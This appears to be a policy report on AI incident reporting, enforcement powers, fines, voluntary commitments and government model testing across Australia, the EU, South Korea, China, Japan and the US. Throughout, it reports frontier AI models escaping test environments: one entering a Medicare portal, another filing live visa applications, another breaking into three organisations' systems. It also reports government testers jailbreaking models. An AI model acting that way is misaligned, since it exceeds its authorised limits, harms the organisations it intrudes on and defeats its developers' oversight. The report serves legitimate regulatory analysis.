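Even if the developer had reported on time, Services Australia could have gone on running a vulnerable portal while regulators in California and the EU knew about it. SB 53 and Article 55 require reports to those regulators, but neither requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered.

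In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance with a definition that fits the case much better. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer applies the definition to an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form but instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Nobody processed the applications and they did no damage, but the model had left its test environment.

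### The rapid review

In September the Australian government commissioned a review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran with five other bodies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Some of the reviewers were therefore examining their own agencies. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's own procedures suit malicious attacks and are not designed to recognise a novel accident of this kind, so the government did not at first consider the wider implications. In 2024 the national auditor had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective,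 according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. The third is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by AI agents. The Medicare incident would have qualified, because the wording does not require injury or damage. But the recommendation creates no duty and sets no deadline. The government also announced six duties the same day, including rapid notification, and it plans more consultation before anyone drafts a bill.

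Other recommendations concern the government's side:

- closer contact with frontier developers, including exchanges of staff
- encouraging those companies to do research and safety work in Australia
- AI training for public servants
- stronger basic cyber defences, with fewer government systems reachable from the internet
- a check of national crisis plans against AI risks by the end of 2026

The most contentious proposal concerns criminal law. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials are to examine penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would punish a company for doing less than could reasonably be expected to keep its models from causing harm. Hacking laws usually require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to someone who intentionally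 gains unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI intended the model to enter the portal. Liability for failure to prevent would depend on what precautions the company took. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. A similar offence for AI could give developers a strong reason to contain their models, but it could also make them slower to report a failure.

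OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have informed the government within days. Such statements are easy to make while no bill exists. The companies' views on near misses, deadlines and penalties will better indicate how much reporting they will accept.

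Members of the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading developers to report safety findings and incidents, because they did not want to rely on companies alone, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert might have shortened the 55 days as well as the 29, if the company had given them access to the logs.

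### Objections, and lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

A lower threshold could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. If one training run in a million produced a near miss, a billion runs would produce a thousand. The UK's data protection regulator faced a similar problem. In September 2018, a few months after a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches took effect across the EU, its then deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said it was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third concerned breaches that turned out not to need reporting. Reporting also burdens companies. Australia's home affairs department has conceded that compliance reporting draws scarce security staff away from responding to incidents, according to geomastery's *a harder target*, a newsletter essay.

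Aviation reporting systems handle far more reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt. Analysts pick out the urgent ones and look for patterns in the rest. EU law requires airlines to report specified events, including near collisions, within 72 hours. An AI regulator could likewise ask companies for quick notice when a model affects people outside the company, and for a monthly summary of internal near misses. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of the serious ones.

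Confidentiality is harder because a candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a prosecutor or someone suing the company would also want to know. Pilots who report to NASA within ten days normally escape a penalty for an inadvertent violation, and NASA removes their names. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The US cyber incident reporting law of 2022 similarly keeps the reports it requires out of evidence in court, but evidence found elsewhere can still be used against the company. GovAI wants governments to try such safe harbours for AI developers.

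Removing names would work less well for AI than for aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account of an unusual breach could identify the company. Governments also have reason to keep a breach secret, at least until somebody fixes the weakness. In the tabled messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

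Some critics doubt that AI needs a reporting system of its own. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the recent testing failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told White's organisation that AI companies calling for new rules may not realise how far existing ones apply. But cyber reporting rules mostly require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it. Services Australia could not report an intrusion it had not noticed, and the only company with a record of the intrusion had no clear duty to report it.

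Reporting rules for frontier developers can miss incidents involving AI models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might never find out. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for independent reporting on open models and agents.

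Duplicate reports burden developers, but governments can reduce the duplication. One breach in 2027 could require notices to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, with different forms and deadlines. US cybersecurity reporting rules multiplied in a similar way, and in 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements across 22 agencies. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, and Article 73 limits what developers must report when another EU law already requires similar reports.

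Staged deadlines reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. On this timetable, OpenAI would have had to send a warning by 13 August and a notice by 15 August, and it would have had until 15 September to correct what it said about the credentials.

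## Regulators, fines and the record of enforcement

A developer that breaks the EU's rules for frontier models risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover. In South Korea the same company would risk a fine of about $20,000, which the government has suspended until January 2027. Regulators also differ in whether they have the power to test a model or take it off the market, and these powers can matter more to a company than the fine.

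### What each regulator can do

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the other rules, including those on hiring software and deepfake labels. If one company makes both a model and the app built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally supervises both.

The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these fail, it can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary, and hire independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under Article 93. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that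 breaches its duties, gives misleading answers or refuses access.

A US state attorney general works more like a litigator than a supervisor. California's attorney general can subpoena documents but has to persuade a court to impose a penalty. SB 53 provides no way to test a model or order its withdrawal.

| Regulator | Demand documents | Test the AI | Order a correction | Remove it | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
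| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National authorities in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes | Can inspect the company | Yes | Can suspend a service that threatens safety | Yes, but suspended |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes, before launch | Yes | Yes | Under other statutes |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | By subpoena | No | No | No | Through a court |

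The powers of the EU's national authorities exist mainly in law rather than in practice. Each member state had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. The others have some time before the main duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, but the labelling duties have applied since August 2026.

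### The largest fine for one breach

In the EU, a developer that releases a frontier model without the required safety evaluations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to mark AI-generated images, but small firms that break this duty pay at most the lower of the two figures.

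In the EU, a company also risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover (€1.4 billion in this example) for using AI for a banned purpose, and up to 1% (€200 million) for misleading a national authority.

In South Korea the maximum fine is 30 million won. Cooley does not list skipping the evaluations among the breaches that carry a fine, so the ministry could fine the developer only if it disobeyed an order to carry them out. A foreign company with more than a trillion won in revenue (about $660 million) also needs a representative in Korea. Paying that person for a year would probably cost more than the fine for not having one.

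The developer would break California's SB 53 only if its own safety framework had promised the evaluations. A court could then impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only large developers face these penalties, so a small company that must publish a transparency report cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish one. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

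| Jurisdiction | Maximum for one breach | Time in which the developer takes in that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €600 million | 11 days |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Half a minute |
| California | $1 million | A little over 20 minutes |
| New York, first breach | $1 million | A little over 20 minutes |
| New York, later breaches | $3 million | A little over an hour |

California would have to prove about 700 violations to reach the EU's maximum fine. SB 53 has no rule for counting them, so a developer that omits four risk assessments from one report might have committed one violation or four.

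These differences affect what a company gains by breaking the rules. If the missing evaluations would have cost €5 million, a company that cared only about money would carry them out in the EU if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 1 in 120. In California it would save money by skipping them even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their own staff, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A recall could cost more than any of these fines. If a fifth of the developer's turnover came from Europe, losing that market for a year would cost it €4 billion in revenue.

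China's generative AI measures contain no fines of their own and refer to other statutes. The privacy law allows fines for serious breaches, but only those involving the mishandling of personal data. The maximum is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, which could reach €1 billion for this developer. A Chinese company usually has more to fear from the regulator taking its service offline than from a fine. Australia has not yet set the penalties that its planned regulator could impose.

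### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year. During that period, the Ministry of Science and ICT generally postpones fines and investigations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials could investigate if a hospital's diagnostic software caused a patient's death, but they would normally not pursue a company that forgot to label its chatbot.

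The duties still apply, and the ministry runs a help desk for companies unsure how to meet them. Other laws, including the personal data law, remain in force with their own penalties.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, thinks the government has drained the law of its force. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published after the ministry released its draft decree in September 2025, Min points out that the ministry itself described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even once it ends, Min considers the fine too small to deter anyone. The decree also kept the law's reach narrow:

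- the ministry could have added uses to the list of high-impact AI, but added none
- it set the compute threshold for frontier duties ten times higher than the EU's
- a business that uses another company's AI need not take separate measures if the developer has already met its obligations
- only large foreign companies need a local representative

Min expected meaningful oversight to come from privacy law instead, and the size of the penalties supports this. In August 2025 South Korea's privacy commission fined the phone company SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

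The criticism of the delay is weaker than the criticism of the fine. Min feared a suspension of several years, but the ministry has so far promised only "at least" one year, and start-ups had a fair complaint about the law's wording. When the law took effect, Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance said that many founders resented having to be the first to comply while key details were unsettled, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). It is unreasonable to fine a company for breaking a rule that officials have not finished explaining. However, the 30 million won limit on fines will remain after the rules are clarified, unless legislators change it.

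The suspension was still in place in December 2026, when employers asked the government to extend it. The ministry had said in January that it might do so if industry conditions warranted it. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that would benefit from light rules, has praised Korea's preference for guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, as Sim Jae-min (2026) reported in *AWS “한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례”*.

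### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

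Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included developers that had not published the training data summary that Article 53 requires. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.

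The Commission became more forceful after the public learned of several break-ins by AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers "to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The demand concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations' systems. Both developers had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these inadequate, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

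In a further request in November, the Commission asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that newer frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

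The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say the Act's exemption for research and pre-market testing covers the labs' tests. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned product trials, and no regulator or court has decided whether it also applies to an agent that escapes from a laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could regulate a model once customers have it but not while its developer is still testing it, which is when both of these companies lost control.

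By early December the AI Office had announced no fine, no compulsory evaluation of a model and no recall. That is not yet a sign of weakness, since under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a formal case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. But campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. In a November letter, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

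That capacity is small. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

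*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) raises a problem that more inspectors would not solve. Developers partly decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose that these were choices. An inspector could confirm that a company ran its evaluation correctly without learning that it had rejected a harder one. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let outsiders compare them while leaving developers free to choose as they liked.

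### Chinese campaigns and removals

Chinese regulators have removed far more AI products than any others discussed here, mostly in campaigns lasting a few months. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a campaign against AI misuse. By June it reported dealing with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents, deleting over 960,000 pieces of content and acting against about 3,700 accounts. The targets included tools for faking faces and voices without consent, and services that had not completed their filing.

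Local offices also handle individual cases. In 2024 the office in Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, warned the operator of an AI writing website because the site had produced prohibited content, and suspended its text generator for 15 days. Large companies are not exempt. The CAC later took action over missing labels against Jianying and Jimeng AI, which both belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

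The campaign figures are hard to interpret because the CAC publishes totals without listing most of the products or explaining what each did wrong, and "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to permanent removal. The totals show that the agency can act quickly and at scale, but not whether it chose the most harmful products or how often it made mistakes.

### Cases under US state laws

The new state laws on frontier models have hardly been tested. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but his office reported no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 when it announced its subpoena in September 2026. No one can bring a case under New York's law or most of Illinois's before 2027.

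Attorneys general have done more with older laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged under consumer protection and fair lending law that Earnest's lending model used the default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest also agreed to test its models and keep records of how it governs them, much as an AI statute might require.

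Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The company sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

Neither state needed an AI law to bring its case, but each case came after the product was already in use. A false advertisement is also easier to discover than a missing safety test, because companies publish their advertisements.

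### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what happens when companies must arrange their own audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose among applicants has had to get an independent auditor to check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $546,500.

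The city's rules narrow the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool counts if its score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides the conclusion people would otherwise have reached. The employer decides whether its own tool meets this test.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, during the law's first year. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

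These figures do not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools because a recruiter was involved. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart from violations, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates that passed the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had a reason to stop using the tool, or to conclude that the law did not apply, rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

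The state comptroller's auditors had better access for their audit of the department, published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These cases deserved a closer look and were not proven breaches, but the gap suggests that the department was missing problems that another public body could see.

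The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. A better helpline would have only partly solved the problem, because applicants can rarely complain about a tool they do not know exists, and an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt does not notify them.

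The study and the audit point to two failures. The law let employers decide whether it covered them without recording their reasons, and the city did little to check. Bigger fines would have fixed neither problem. If an employer thinks it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, even the $546,500 maximum is an expected cost of only about $550. A requirement to register each hiring tool and explain any claimed exemption in writing would at least have given inspectors a list to work from. The EU will require this of developers from December 2027, but not of the private employers that use their products.

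## Voluntary commitments and government testing agreements

New York City could fine employers over their hiring software, but it rarely found out which ones had broken the law. A voluntary commitment carries no fine, so it works only if someone notices when a company breaks it and the company then loses something, such as customers, a government contract, a lawsuit, or the goodwill of legislators considering a stricter law.

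### How a promise can bind without a fine

A hospital choosing between two chatbots may prefer the one whose developer lets outsiders test it. But a developer's reputation depends on information that the developer mostly controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. Customers did not know about those concerns at the time, so they could not take them into account.

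A government can also limit its purchases to companies that accept its conditions, as US agencies must when buying language models under the 2025 order on "ideological neutrality". This matters much more to a company that sells mainly to ministries than to one with hundreds of millions of private users.

Companies may accept a mild pledge in the hope of avoiding a strict law, but this incentive lasts only as long as they believe a law may follow. The Biden administration called the pledges it secured an "important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

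Finally, a court or regulator may hold a company to what it said. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking a public promise. In 2014 Snapchat settled the commission's charges that it had falsely told users their messages would disappear. It paid no fine but accepted 20 years of outside monitoring of its privacy practices. The charges were possible because the promise was specific. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to "prioritise" safety research.

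### Pledges from Washington, Hiroshima and Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. The first was to test their systems' security before release, partly with independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They also promised to:

- share information about risks with governments and one another
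- protect the weights of unreleased models
- make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research harms to society, such as discrimination
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

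The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on sale, so a company whose next model matched GPT-4 had not promised to test it. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). No comprehensive federal law has replaced it. The 2023 commitments should therefore still apply by their own terms, although the administration that negotiated them has left office.

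The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through a process named after its Hiroshima summit. The code's 11 actions overlap heavily with the White House list, and add risk management policies, technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire on how developers apply the code, and about 20 organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, but journalists and competitors can dispute specific claims in them.

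The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Four more joined later, and the signatories include Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies as well as American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

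That promise to stop goes further than anything in California's SB 53, which requires a company to have a framework but does not require it to rule anything out. However, the company sets the threshold and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, would have broken the Seoul promise only if the safeguards left the risk above a level that OpenAI itself considered intolerable.

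| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | None | Nobody in particular |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Open to any developer | None | The OECD publishes developers' own answers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | February 2025 for frameworks | Nobody in particular |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors whom the companies hire |

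Governments have since become keener on self-regulation. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the 2023 summit at Bletchley focused on safety.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the six. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond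 test environments.

The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control. Suppose a model in training starts probing a hospital's computer network. The first layer, technical controls, should detect and stop this. The second, an internal team, checks that the controls worked and that engineers fixed the weakness. The third, an outside auditor or evaluator, assesses whether the controls work in general. The fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors, receives reports from the other three and makes sure managers act on them. The controls must also cover biological and chemical risks.

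The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
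| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the Accord | 31 January 2027 (a goal, not a firm promise) |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But, as Stan points out, the Accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves.

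The Accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the worst risks from the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the signatories had to use accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Illinois, by comparison, will forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the frontier developers they audit.

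Even a well-qualified auditor may lack good tools. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The task force can press a company that misses a deadline. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Because its members are so senior, the task force could put pressure on a company that needs the government's favour, but it could also excuse a company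 the government already favours.

The threat of a federal law is weak. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus in Congress "elusive". Some states already require safety frameworks by law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

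Courts may give the Accord more force than the White House has. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach already relies on California's law against computer intrusion, which applies regardless of what the company promised. In a future negligence case, a plaintiff could cite the Accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a false claim of compliance as deception, but Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

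### What government testers see, and when

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government institute examine a model. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US equivalent, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year.

Politico reported in 2024 that most leading developers had not let the UK institute test models before release, although they had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing (*Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw (*Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model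 AI Programs with White House*).

The two institutes ran their first joint test in 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its abilities in biology, hacking and software development with those of earlier models. The model solved 36% of the UK institute's hacking challenges for people with some training, against 29% for the best earlier model. The institutes also tried to get past its safeguards with "jailbreaks", instructions that trick a model into answering forbidden questions, and mostly succeeded. Anthropic's release of the model in October was defensible, because similar tricks worked on other companies' models and this one was not thought capable enough to be very dangerous. But the public learned that its safeguards were weak only when the institutes published their results four weeks later.

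Testers have since gained deeper access. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025) that it gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of the model with some protections switched off, and the internal reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. This let the testers look for weaknesses in each part of the system separately, whereas an outsider who sees only refusals cannot tell which part produced them. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

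This work seems to have made models harder to misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK institute said it had found a jailbreak for every system it tested, and that each one worked across many forbidden questions. But its experts needed only ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute cannot say how much of that improvement came from its own reports.

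Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can stop a release because of a bad result. The UK's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI create no legal obligations. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but the company would decide what to do. An institute that relies on developers for access also has a reason to be tactful in public, since a developer that dislikes its reports could give it less time with the next model. In return for access, the institute can offer expertise that companies lack, including secret information about weapons.

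Tests before release also come too late for some accidents. An agreement that covers only models being prepared for release would not have alerted testers to the OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal.

US arrangements have become less transparent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It is sensible to keep test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. Secrecy about the review procedure is harder to justify, since outsiders then cannot tell which models the government reviews or what happens when one does badly.

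At least one developer now wants to replace voluntary testing with a legal requirement. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside independent assessment and the company's own tests.

### Japan and Australia

Japan put its voluntary approach into a statute. The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, requires companies that develop or use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies guidance and advice. The act sets no fines for ignoring that advice and gives the government no power to order a product off the market. Officials have suggested they could publicise the names of the worst offenders, which may be a stronger threat in Japan's close-knit business world than elsewhere.

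Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply, with their own penalties. The act adds a way for the government to make requests. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible, said that legal measures were possible if nothing improved. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators that can impose fines, including those in Britain and the EU, were pressing X at the same time, so the case is poor evidence that requests alone are enough.

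Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 was aimed mainly at organisations that use AI. Nine of its ten guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones the government proposed on the same day. The tenth was to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI systems, whereas the tenth mandatory guardrail was to carry out a conformity assessment. Organisations had a practical reason to adopt the standard early, because they would then have done much of the work the proposed law would require. They lost that reason when the government dropped the mandatory guardrails.

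In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, replaced the standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. This condenses the ten guardrails into six practices:

1. decide who is accountable
2. understand the impacts and plan for them
3. measure and manage risks
4. share essential information
5. test and monitor
6. maintain human control

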